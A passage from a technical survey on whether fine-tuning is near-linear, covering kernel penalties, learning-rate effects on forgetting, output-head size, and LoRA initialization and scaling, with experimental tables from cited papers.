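where β_pre is the coefficient at the end of pretraining.

Many sets of coefficients can fit a small fine-tuning dataset exactly. Theorem 4.1 identifies the one that training finds: it has the smallest total penalty, where a coefficient z on a coordinate with starting kernel K₀ costs

q(z) = (K₀/4) × [1 − √(1 + (2z/K₀)²) + (2z/K₀) arcsinh(2z/K₀)].

When |z| is much smaller than K₀, this penalty is approximately z²/(2K₀), which is quadratic in z. When |z| is much larger, it is approximately (|z|/2)(ln(4|z|/K₀) − 1). The logarithm changes slowly, so the penalty is nearly proportional to |z|. Splitting a coefficient of 1 into two halves cuts a squared penalty in half but leaves an absolute-value penalty unchanged. The squared penalty therefore spreads the solution over many coordinates, while the absolute-value penalty tends to produce solutions that use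 few.

As a coefficient moves from 0 to z, its kernel grows from K₀ to √(K₀² + 4z²). The kernel hardly changes if K₀ is much larger than |z| (the lazy regime) and grows many times over if K₀ is much smaller than |z| (the rich regime).

With c = 0.001 and s = 0, a coordinate that pretraining used and raised to 1 has a starting kernel of 2.002, while an unused coordinate left at 0 has a starting kernel of 0.004. Giving the used coordinate a coefficient of 1 in fine-tuning incurs a penalty of 0.23, compared with 2.95 for the unused one, about thirteen times as much. If the fine-tuning data consist of one example in which both coordinates and the target equal 1, any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit it. Training puts 0.998 on the used coordinate and 0.002 on the unused one.

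The network fine-tunes in one of four regimes, depending on its initialization. The table gives an example of each, again comparing a coordinate that pretraining raised to 1 with an unused one.

| Regime | Initialization | Cost of a new feature ÷ cost of reuse | Growth of the reused feature's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c = 0.001, s = 0.99 | 21 | 1.12 times |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | c = 0.001, s = −0.9 | 3.9 | 10 times |
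| Rich, nearly independent of pretraining | c = 0.001, s = −0.9999 | 1.7 | 10,000 times |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | c = 100, s = 0 | 1.0 | 1.00001 times |

In the last row, the initial weights are so large that pretraining barely changes them, and nothing the network learned from it carries over. The forum post on infinite-width networks described this situation. In the third row, the ratio falls to 1 only in the limit as s approaches −1.

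The two rich rows illustrate a trade-off that Anguita and colleagues prove for every initialization. Suppose the penalty locally grows as the new coefficient to the power p and shrinks as the pretrained coefficient to the power r. Then p lies between 1 and 2, r lies between 0 and 1, and p − r is at least 1. A network therefore cannot combine a pure absolute-value penalty (p = 1) with the full discount for pretrained features (r = 1).

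Which regime generalizes best depends on how the tasks overlap. If the new task uses exactly the same coordinates as the old one, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime has the lowest error. If it uses only a few of them, the rich, pretraining-dependent regime does better because it can drop the rest. If the tasks share no coordinates, depending on pretraining as little as possible works best. When there is too little pretraining data, the relative scale hardly matters because there is little to reuse. These predictions come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and they matched simulations with 5,000 input coordinates.

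To test the idea in deeper networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 CIFAR-100 image classes and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking the initial weights of all but the last stage before pretraining, which corresponds to a negative s, improved accuracy after fine-tuning. Enlarging all the weights reduced it. Shrinking the output layer after pretraining helped when the number of fine-tuning images was intermediate. Smaller early layers still helped with a different optimizer, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the fine-tuning images were house numbers, but the scaling factors did not always rank in the same order.

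In the final layer, fine-tuning also reduced the number of dimensions the activations used, and nearly all the remaining ones were already present after pretraining, as the theory predicts for the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. But these networks use batch normalization, so shrinking the weights of the layer before it leaves the normalized output the same and makes each gradient step larger relative to the weights. Part of the effect may therefore come from the change in effective learning rate.

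The transformer experiment used a model with a single hidden layer, pretrained on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning then used nine moduli: the three original ones, three that shared prime factors with them, and three that had only new prime factors. Smaller initial embedding weights generally gave lower validation error, and the moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder.

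None of this work involved text, and the theory differs from ordinary language-model fine-tuning in two ways. It resets the network's output to zero, whereas a language model starts fine-tuning with its pretrained outputs. It also varies the initialization before pretraining, which someone who downloads a finished model cannot change. They can still change the scale of any new weights they add, such as adapters, and the size of the training steps.

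### How large steps push training out of the lazy regime

The formula for the penalty assumes infinitesimal steps, which keep 2(w⁺w⁻ + v⁺v⁻) constant at K₀, its value when fine-tuning begins. A step of ordinary size instead multiplies this quantity by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to a coefficient. A hundred steps with ηg = 0.1 reduce it to 37% of K₀, while a thousand steps with ηg = 0.01, for which ηg adds up to the same total, leave 90%. A large learning rate thus has the same effect as smaller starting weights, which make training richer.

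Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, showed this in a similar network with 100 coordinates and one product per coefficient. Pretraining had used coordinates 23 to 66, and the fine-tuning task needed 0 to 45, so coordinates 46 to 66 mattered only for the old task. There were fewer fine-tuning examples than coordinates, so the network could fit the data without losing its old coefficients. Unlike Anguita and colleagues, they started fine-tuning from the pretrained coefficients. After training to nearly zero loss, runs with small steps stayed closer to the pretrained solution, while runs with large steps lost much more of coordinates 46 to 66.

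They found a similar pattern in four language models with a billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each one on the preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, using AdamW, a batch size of 256 and a range of learning rates, each held constant after a short warm-up. Each run ended when validation loss stopped improving or after 30,000 steps. To measure forgetting, they tracked average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. Every run lost accuracy, and at any given training loss, runs with higher learning rates had lost more.

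Rofin and colleagues measured feature drift by comparing the hidden-layer activations of the base and fine-tuned models. They found the k directions along which each model's activations vary most, then computed the average angle between the two sets of directions. The angle is zero if both sets span the same k-dimensional subspace. At equal training loss, higher learning rates again produced larger angles. For Gemma 3, this measure correlated almost perfectly with drift measured using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. Results on a second fine-tuning dataset, Tülu 3, were similar.

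They conclude that low learning rates keep fine-tuning in the lazy regime. This is plausible, but they inferred it from activations, without computing a kernel or comparing the models with linearized ones. Hidden activations also move during lazy training, because a first-order expansion applies to them as well as to the output, so a measured rotation does not by itself show that the output gradients have changed. The dependence on learning rate also suggests that some of the training was not lazy, because a linear model trained with squared loss and plain gradient descent reaches the same solution from the same start at any stable learning rate. However, these experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW, with which the learning rate can affect the solution even in a linear model.

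### Sharpness and the edge of stability

An experiment by Rofin and colleagues suggests why a higher learning rate causes more drift for the same reduction in loss. They computed the loss and the angle at points along each of the first hundred steps of fine-tuning OLMo. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, while the loss fell more and more slowly.

In a quadratic approximation, the step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η(1 − ηh/2), where h is the curvature of the loss along the step. The rotation is proportional to η, so the rotation per unit decrease in loss is proportional to 1/(1 − ηh/2). This factor is about 1.1 when ηh is 0.2, 2 when ηh is 1, and 10 when ηh is 1.8. At ηh = 2, the step no longer lowers the loss.

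Only the product of learning rate and curvature matters in this formula, so a model in a sharply curved region should behave like one trained with a higher learning rate. The usual measure of curvature is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Rofin and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and started from later pretraining checkpoints, which were sharper. Those models rotated more per step and overshot the lowest loss along the step more often, as did models trained at higher learning rates.

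The curvature at which progress stops, 2/η, also matters in longer runs. When researchers train a network on all its data at once with a fixed learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then fluctuate around it, which is called the edge of stability. With squared loss, sharpness is nearly proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, so the kernel changes as sharpness fluctuates. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) asked whether the kernel's direction changes too.

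Kernel-target alignment measures how well the kernel lines up with the labels. If K is the kernel matrix on the training inputs and y is the vector of labels, the alignment is yᵀKy divided by ‖y‖²‖K‖. A high value means that the labels lie mostly along the kernel's leading components, which a network learns fastest. The experiments measured this alignment in a two-layer linear network, a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and a small vision transformer trained on the same images. Each network was trained from the same initialization at several learning rates until the loss was about the same. Higher learning rates produced better-aligned kernels.

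The alignment rose mainly while sharpness was falling. In the four-layer network, it rose by 0.029 over six steps of falling sharpness, fell by 0.021 over the next fifteen as sharpness grew again, and then rose by 0.019 over three. In the vision transformer, the alignment rose by 0.0100, 0.0065 and 0.0046 during three periods of falling sharpness and lost less than it had gained between them, so it rose overall.

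The two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Early in training, its weights approach a form in which the output on the training set is av, where a is the norm of the output layer's weights and v is a vector with one entry per example. The kernel is then a²XᵀX + vvᵀ, where X is the matrix of inputs. Once the output matches the labels y, v equals y/a, so the second term is yyᵀ/a² and is exactly aligned with the labels. Halving a then divides the first term by four and multiplies the second by four. When a is large, the first term accounts for most of the sharpness, and instability that reduces a also turns the kernel toward the labels.

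This result qualifies the earlier finding that a large starting kernel makes training lazy. A large kernel also lowers the highest stable learning rate. Above that limit, training is unstable and can shrink the kernel until stability returns. None of the three networks was pretrained, so the experiments do not show how often fine-tuning takes steps large enough to change the kernel this way.

### Longer pretraining and forgetting

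Rofin and colleagues use sharpness to explain catastrophic overtraining, in which a model with more pretraining can perform worse after fine-tuning than an earlier checkpoint. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. This raises the sharpness limit 2/η and lets the model settle in a sharper region. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate then changes the model's features more.

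Measuring the true sharpness of a large model takes too much computation, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding tiny random changes to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions shifted. They had checked this estimate against the true value in a model with 14 million weights. In five models with public checkpoints, sharpness grew during pretraining. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with a constant learning rate that was reduced only at the end of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat until the reduction and then rose steeply. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting and feature drift surged at the same point in pretraining.

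The timing is good evidence for the explanation, but a direct test did not support it. Rofin and colleagues resumed pretraining of SmolLM3 from a checkpoint for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, and in a second run reduced the rate to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness should have risen only in the second run, but it followed a similar course in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training data interfered, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

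### The size of the output head

The size of a new output head affects how much the rest of the model has to change. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, write the scores as f(x) = Vφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the vector of last-layer activations, V is the head's weight matrix and b is a vector of constants. With several classes, the kernel between two inputs is a matrix with one row and one column per class. They split it into two components:

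K(x, x′) = P + F, where P = (⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ + 1)I and F = V J(x) J(x′)ᵀ Vᵀ.

P comes from training the head, and F comes from training everything below it. I is the identity matrix, and J(x) contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights below the head. V appears twice in F but not in P.

A gradient step on one example x₁ with output derivative χ changes the activations on another input x by −ηJ(x)J(x₁)ᵀVᵀχ, to first order. Multiplying this change by the head V gives the resulting change in the scores. If V is ten times larger, a step with the same η and χ moves the activations ten times as far and changes the scores through them a hundred times as much. The activations therefore need to move only a tenth as far to produce a given change in the scores. Enlarging the head thus works like the large output factor that Chizat and colleagues used to make almost any model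 lazy.

Malladi and colleagues trained only the head before full fine-tuning. This step, called linear probing, enlarges the head as a side effect, because scaling up a head that already classifies most examples correctly lowers the cross-entropy loss, and only the head can change during probing. On three-class Amazon reviews with RoBERTa-base, probing raised the head's norm from 0.95 to 120, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.95. Probing also shrinks the output derivatives at the start of full training.

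Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned models on the Amazon reviews with and without probing first, then tested them on those reviews and three other sentiment datasets. They measured the distance between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning.

| Test data | Activation change, no probing | Activation change, probing first | Accuracy, no probing | Accuracy, probing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
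| Amazon | 19.4 | 2.3 | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| Dynasent | 18.0 | 2.5 | 44.3% | 45.4% |
| SemEval | 16.8 | 2.1 | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| SST-5 | 18.4 | 1.9 | 72.5% | 73.8% |

Fine-tuning after probing changed the activations seven to ten times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, with about the same accuracy. Much of the change in ordinary fine-tuning was therefore unnecessary for the task. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the head's size, because the best learning rate after probing was 0.000001, a tenth of the rate used without it.

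In a second experiment, Tomihari and Sato tested the effect of the head's size more directly by multiplying the head by factors from 0.1 to 100 just before full training. On SST-5, larger heads almost always led to smaller activation changes, both with and without probing. At the same head norm, models that had gone through probing changed less, which is consistent with their smaller output derivatives. The clearest exception was CB, an inference dataset with only 225 training examples.

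They also computed the two components at the start of full training. If F depended only on the head's size, it would grow with the square of the head's norm. On CB, the norm rose 26-fold after probing, which predicts a 680-fold increase in F. The measured increase was about 520-fold. On RTE, the predicted increase was about 1,600-fold and the measured increase was 295-fold. Probing also changes the head's direction, so the predictions and measurements need not match exactly.

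As a result, F's share of the predicted change in scores on CB rose from 20% to nearly 100%. With a large head, small movements in the activations have large effects on the scores. Probing first therefore makes the lower layers move much less but account for more of the predicted change.

All of these derivations assume that a single epoch of first-order training approximates the whole run. They explain how far activations move if fine-tuning is lazy, but do not test whether it is. The experiments use a real language model, but with a newly added classifier. A model that generates text keeps its pretrained output head, which is already adapted to the activations below it.

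### The output head in reinforcement learning

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies the same split to a model that generates text. Pythia 2.8B first learned from example instructions and answers, then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. An existing reward model supplied the rewards, and the learning rate was 0.0000001. The analysis uses the kernel at the current weights, so the formula applies to each small step whether or not the kernel changes over the run.

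P depends only on the similarity between last-layer activations, which is often high during generation even when the prompts are unrelated. Across 500 prompts, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If the similarity is never negative, reinforcing a sampled word through P raises that word's score more than any other word's in every context, including contexts where it makes no sense. The model tends to sample words that already have high probability, so rewarding them makes its predictions more concentrated.

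The experimental results are consistent with this. The entropy of the model's first word, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, fell with every epoch of training, and sampled answers became less varied. Other mechanisms could also cause that decline, since any method that reinforces a model's own successful answers tends to concentrate probability on them.

To distinguish contexts, the model has to rely on F, which contains the output head. Tomihari therefore expected the head to change early, and it did reach its final position sooner than any other part of the network. The measurement scaled each part's movement to equal one at the end of training, so it shows when each part moved, not how far.

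Training the head alone for one epoch before full reinforcement learning barely raised the reward, but the reward then jumped in the first epoch of full training and exceeded that of standard GRPO. Although this procedure resembles probing, it did not reduce the change in activations. The head's average norm rose only from 0.9892 to 0.9893 during the head-only epoch, so the mechanism that limits changes to features after probing was absent. The largest changes were in the scores of particular words and symbols, such as "Supplementary" and the end-of-text marker. Tomihari suggests that these changes make F more useful for the training that follows.

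## Whether low-rank adapters keep fine-tuning near-linear

LoRA software usually computes the adapted weight matrix as W₀ + sBA, where W₀ is the pretrained matrix, s is a fixed scaling factor, and the adapter matrices A and B start as random and zero, respectively. The adapter's rank r limits the rank of the weight change but not its size, so a low-rank update is not necessarily near-linear.

The term "kernel regime" is also ambiguous in papers on LoRA. It can mean that the network responds linearly to the weight change sBA, or that it responds linearly to A and B, the weights that training adjusts. The first can hold without the second because BA is a product.

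### The adapter's kernel at the start

Let z be the vector of inputs to the adapted layer, and let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to that layer's outputs. In full fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is gzᵀ, so the layer contributes ⟨g, g′⟩⟨z, z′⟩ to the neural tangent kernel between two inputs. With LoRA, the gradient is sg(Az)ᵀ with respect to B and sBᵀgzᵀ with respect to A. The gradient for A is zero at the start because B is zero. Only B learns at first, and the layer's contribution to the kernel is

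s²⟨g, g′⟩⟨Az, Az′⟩.

The only difference from full fine-tuning, apart from the factor s², is that the random matrix A compresses z to r numbers. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections roughly preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues use it to prove that the LoRA kernel is close to the full one. Suppose s is 1, the entries of A have variance 1/r and there are N training examples. The probability that any kernel entry is off by more than a fraction ε of the largest possible entry is then at most

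4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4).

The required rank grows only with the logarithm of N, but roughly with 1/ε². For 32 examples and an error of 10%, the formula gives a guarantee only above a rank of about 3,700, almost five times the width of RoBERTa-base. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. At rank 8, the error in ⟨Az, Az′⟩ for two perpendicular inputs is typically 35% of the product of their lengths. If 24 adapted matrices contribute equally, their independent errors partly cancel, leaving about 7%.

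The theorem does not show that LoRA makes training near-linear. Its proof assumes that B stays so close to zero that A never changes, and Malladi and colleagues note that it explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning already shows kernel behaviour. Their argument that LoRA inherits this behaviour also assumes that the rank stays a fixed fraction of the width as the network grows. In practice, adapters for Llama models usually have ranks between 4 and 64, while the models have widths above 4,000.

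The size of the starting kernel depends on the initialization. If the entries of A have variance σ², the kernel of the adapted weights is on average s²rσ² times its size in full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato derived this factor for a two-layer linear network with s equal to 1. In the infinite-width analysis of *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the adapter and full fine-tuning kernels coincide when the rank equals the width n and the variance is 1/n. This condition is less strict than it seems, because at lower ranks this variance mainly shrinks the kernel, to r/n of its full size on average, and a higher learning rate can compensate.

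Liang and colleagues report that standard LoRA software uses a variance of 1/(3n). With a rank of 8, a width of 768 and s equal to 1, the kernel then starts at 1/288 of its full size. Tomihari and Sato measured a reduction of the same order when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with a new output head on CB. The part of the kernel that comes from the layers below the head had a norm of 13.9 in full fine-tuning and 0.0226 with LoRA, about 600 times smaller. This part accounted for 20% of the predicted change in scores in full fine-tuning but only 0.04% with LoRA, so LoRA at first trained almost only the head. By the end of training, the head's norm had risen from 0.95 to 1.43 with LoRA, but only to 0.96 with full fine-tuning. A higher learning rate for LoRA could also have caused this larger rise.

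### A linear network with a product inside it

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima*, assume that the network responds linearly to the weight change. They base this assumption on the experiments of Malladi and colleagues and do not test it themselves. The output in their analysis is

f(x; θ₀) + ⟨G(x), BA⟩,

where G(x) is the gradient with respect to the adapted weights at their pretrained values. The output is linear in BA but quadratic in A and B together, so A can learn and the adapter's own kernel can change. This is a weaker assumption than the one in the random-projection argument, where A stays random.

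Because of the product, gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a spurious local minimum, a point that is better than all its neighbours but worse than the best solution. Jang and colleagues prove that this generically cannot happen if

r(r + 1)/2 > KN,

where K is the number of outputs and N the number of training examples. Strictly, the result holds for almost every choice of a tiny random penalty added to the loss. They also prove that full fine-tuning of the linearized network always has a best solution with a rank small enough that r(r + 1)/2 is at most KN, provided a best solution exists.

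With two outputs, the theorem's condition is met at rank 11 for 32 examples and at rank 200 for 10,000. For a model that scores a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the condition requires a rank of 316 even to learn a single word in a single context. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lower ranks may also work. Still, the theorem provides little information about ordinary training on text.

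To check the theorem, Jang and colleagues trained linearized versions of RoBERTa-base on 32 examples from each of six tasks. All runs on a task reached the same final loss, but lower-rank runs took longer, and full fine-tuning was faster than low-rank training. They suspect that a low rank creates plateaus or saddle points, where the gradient is small. The kernel's starting size may also contribute, since it is proportional to r when s and the variance of A are fixed. If their suspicion is right, the product of the adapter matrices can cause a plateau in a LoRA training curve even when the network responds linearly to its weights.

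### How the product leaves the near-linear regime

The smallest model of an adapter is f = w₀ + sba, with a starting at 1 and b at 0. Its kernel is s²(a² + b²), which starts at s². Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a² − b² keeps its starting value of 1. It follows that a² + b² = √(1 + 4a²b²). If training changes the output by Δ, then ab = Δ/s, and the kernel grows by a factor of

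√(1 + 4Δ²/s²).

| Scale s | Output change Δ | Final a | Final b | Change predicted by linearized model | Kernel growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 1.02 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4.1 times |
| 16 | 2 | 1.008 | 0.124 | 1.98 | 1.03 times |

The adapter has rank one in every row, but it is near-linear in the first and last rows and clearly nonlinear in the middle one. The scale s acts like the output factor of Chizat and colleagues. The adapter's output starts at exactly zero, so it meets their condition on the starting output.

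LoRA software usually sets s to α/r, where the user chooses the constant α. *LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) used values of α and r that give s = 1 for RoBERTa-base and s = 0.25 or 2 for Llama-7b, so s = 16 is well above these settings.

Adam makes the adapter less linear than the table suggests. The gradient for a is proportional to b, so under plain gradient descent a barely moves while b is small. Adam largely ignores the size of the gradient, so a moves at full speed almost from the start. If a and b move equally fast, as in an idealized sign-based method, the kernel grows by a factor of 1 + 2Δ/s, which is 1.2, 5 and 1.25 for the three rows of the table.

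Width also affects how near-linear an adapter stays. *LoRA+* analyses the model f(x) = (w₀ + baᵀ)x, where b is a single number and a has one entry for each of n inputs. Suppose each input has magnitude one, a·x starts at 1 and b starts at 0. With the adapter's output scaled by s, the kernel on this example is s²((a·x)² + nb²), so when n is large, even a small b can enlarge it considerably. Under gradient flow, changing the output by Δ multiplies the kernel by √(1 + 4nΔ²/s²). With 768 inputs and an output change of 2, the kernel grows 7-fold for s = 16 and 111-fold for s = 1. If 24 such adapters shared the change equally at s = 1, each one's kernel would still grow 4.7-fold.

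These figures show that the 3% in the scalar example cannot be applied to a wide layer. They are not estimates for a real model, where the growth also depends on how sensitive the output is to each layer. Growth in overall size does not affect kernel alignment, so it is compatible with the high alignments Wang and colleagues measured in their LoRA runs.

### Which matrix starts at zero

An adapter can also start with a random B and with A set to zero. The two choices are equivalent in the scalar model but not in a wide layer. In the model with 768 inputs and s = 1, if b starts at 1 and a at zero, an output change of 2 enlarges the kernel by only 1%. The value of b rises by only 0.3%, so nearly all the learning happens in a. With the usual choice of b = 0, the same output change enlarges the kernel 111-fold, as a·x grows from 1 to 7.5 and b reaches 0.27.

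Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the infinite-width limit at fixed rank. They find that starting B at zero permits higher learning rates but can make Az large while BAz stays small, which they call internal instability. Starting A at zero avoids this instability but leaves B undertrained. In their language model experiments, starting B at zero generally gave better results. This suggests that the less linear choice often works better, but they compared performance and learning rates, not kernels, and faster optimization could also explain the difference.

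*Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) recommends starting both matrices at nonzero values, which made LoRA more robust to learning rates that were too low. This adds noise to the pretrained weights, but fine-tuning corrected the noise when the starting values were not too large. In the scalar model, a nonzero b raises the starting kernel from s²a² to s²(a² + b²), so the same learning rate changes the output faster. A larger starting kernel also tends to make training lazier, though the study's evidence is about performance and doesn't show whether training was lazy.

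*Stable-LoRA* (2026) takes the opposite approach and shrinks A early in training. In one set of mathematical reasoning tests, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The paper also found that B's norm grew quickly from zero while A's stayed steady and larger. A matrix's norm is a poor guide to its effect on any particular input. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, training can double Az for one input z while raising the norm of A by less than 0.1% on average. The steady norm therefore doesn't show that A acts as a fixed random projection, which would make the adapter linear in B. Comparing Az before and after training would be a better test.

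### What learning-rate experiments say about the regime

One step of gradient descent on the model in *LoRA+* changes the output by

−ηU(b²‖x‖² + (a·x)²) + η²U²b(a·x)‖x‖²,

where U is the error and s is 1. As in the two-weight model, the first part is the current kernel's prediction and the last part comes from changing a and b at once. If only b mattered, the adapter would behave as though a were frozen, and its output would be linear in the weights that move.

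*LoRA+* proves that a single learning rate cannot train both adapter matrices, A and B, efficiently as the width n grows, because the changes due to A and B cannot both stay at a constant size from step to step. Making A's rate proportional to 1/n and keeping B's constant solves the problem. In tests on RoBERTa-base and GPT-2, the best results came with a much higher rate for B than for A, and the advantage was larger on the harder tasks. Separate rates also improved Llama-7b's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 1.3% when the model was trained on 100,000 instruction examples. On MNLI, an inference task that is fairly easy for Llama-7b, equal rates worked nearly as well as any others.

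Hayou, Ghosh and Yu say this pattern arises because harder tasks need more efficient feature learning. However, they define feature learning as a change in the adapter's output BAz that neither vanishes nor explodes as the network gets wider. An adapter with a frozen A can meet this definition even though BAz is then linear in B. The whole network may still be nonlinear in B, because a sizeable change in one layer's output can alter the gradients of the layers above it. Better accuracy with separate learning rates therefore doesn't show how much the kernel changed.

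*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to ranks that grow with width. Its scaling rules aim to keep layer outputs bounded and to keep their updates from vanishing over a fixed number of steps. These rules are for avoiding lazy training in the wide limit, and we can't use them to tell whether a given rank-8 adapter is lazy.

*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links learning rate to nonlinear behaviour more directly. It studies a quadratic model in which both the strength and the direction of features can change, and it assumes that post-training changes the pretrained features only slightly. It focuses on effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which an adapter spreads its weight change.

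In reinforcement learning without a baseline (a reference value subtracted from the rewards of a group of answers), a high learning rate raises the expected effective rank at every update and a low one reduces it. With a baseline, a high learning rate can lower it. The learning rate thus affects the shape of the weight change as well as the speed of training. A dependence on learning rate in a real run would not by itself prove that the network was nonlinear, because reinforcement learning samples new answers as the model changes.

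### Nonlinearity in the frozen layers

Raising s makes the output more nearly linear in A and B, but it does not make the rest of the network linear. The adapter still needs a weight change sBA of about the same size to change the output by a given amount, whatever the value of s. The effect of that change passes through activation functions and frozen attention layers, whose gradients still depend on their inputs.

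Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, isolate this source of nonlinearity. They start with a network λᵀσ(Wx), where σ is the activation function and there are k hidden neurons. The training labels come from a second network with the same weights, except that W becomes W + ξcuᵀ. The added matrix has rank one, c and u are unit vectors, and ξ sets the size of the change. When ξ is close to zero, a linearized model describes the change well. When ξ is about √k, the added matrix is comparable in norm to W and the linear approximation fails.

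They prove that gradient descent can still find the right direction u in this nonlinear case. If the pretrained features are perpendicular to one another, this takes about dk⁴/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the allowed error. Learning the same function from scratch can take far longer. The result doesn't involve the product BA, because training adjusts only u and keeps a random guess for c.

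This is a clear counterexample to the idea that low rank implies near-linear training, but it is less clear how often real adapters resemble it. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a new direction perpendicular to every pretrained feature. The added matrix also starts at its full magnitude, whereas a standard adapter starts at zero and may never grow that large.

### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

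If LoRA and full fine-tuning both follow nearly the same fixed kernel, they should perform similarly. Malladi and colleagues compared them on prompt-based tasks with RoBERTa-base, using plain stochastic gradient descent, and also ran kernel regression with each method's starting kernel. The scores below are accuracies in percent with 64 examples per class, except for the paraphrase task QQP, which uses F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

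| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full kernel | LoRA kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| MR | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| CR | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| QQP | 69.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 63.9 |

LoRA stays within one point of full fine-tuning on every task. On the three sentiment tasks (SST-2, MR and CR), both kernels also come within a point of the corresponding trained model. On the three sentence-pair tasks, the LoRA kernel falls 4.4 to 7.8 points behind LoRA training, a larger gap than that between the full kernel and full fine-tuning. This could mean that training A helps on those tasks, or that the starting projection loses information. The scores on RTE and QQP also varied by several points between training sets. The agreement between LoRA and full fine-tuning does not show whether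 LoRA training is near-linear, since two nonlinear methods can reach the same accuracy.

Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, compare outputs instead of accuracies. On the CoLA training set, they measured how far the scores of a rank-8 adapter were from those of full fine-tuning, relative to the size of the fully fine-tuned scores. They chose the adapter's starting matrices to bring the two models closer together, and their method converged faster and performed better than existing LoRA variants. But neither model was linearized, so the comparison does not test near-linearity. They assume near-linearity in their theory, where they also drop the term in which A and B change together.

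Their analysis yields a prediction that could be used to test whether an adapter stays near-linear. When a linearized adapter is trained to convergence with squared loss, s affects only how fast it learns, not its final predictions. In the scalar model, however, s determines how much of the change comes from a and how much from b. An experiment could train the same adapter at several values of s, adjust the learning rate to compensate, and compare the predictions on new inputs. Systematic differences would be evidence that the adapter had left the near-linear regime.

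## Experiments that replace the fine-tuned model with a linear one

The theorems give conditions under which fine-tuning must be near-linear. To test whether an actual run is near-linear, researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with a linear substitute. Kernel regression fits the training labels using the pretrained model's gradients, without any fine-tuning. Post-hoc linearization puts the weights from ordinary fine-tuning into the model's first-order expansion around the pretrained weights. Linearized training trains that expansion from the start, so it can reach different weights.

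### Fourteen tasks and three tests

Malladi and colleagues used the first two substitutes on fourteen text classification tasks, with prompt-based fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base (125 million weights) on 16 or 64 examples per class. For each task and training set size, they drew five training sets and trained on each with both SGD and Adam. They used the sign-based kernels for the Adam runs.

They applied three tests:

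- The kernel solves the task if kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
- Linearization holds if the post-hoc linearized model improves on the pretrained model by at least half as much as fine-tuning does.
- Features count as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries is below 2, meaning twice their original size.

The linearization test is stricter than their formal definition because the expansion must stay accurate all the way from the pretrained weights to the final ones, whereas the definition covers only one step at a time. They set the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying scores.

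Eight of the fourteen tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues name TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA as consistent failures and discuss AG News as a special case. By elimination, the eight are the four sentiment tasks, Subj, RTE, MRPC and QQP, although they also describe linearization on RTE as weak.

The table compares SGD fine-tuning with regression on the ordinary kernel. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for MRPC and QQP, which use F1. The runs with 512 examples per class used three training sets instead of five.

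| Task | What the model decides | Fine-tuned, 16 | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuned, 512 | Kernel, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
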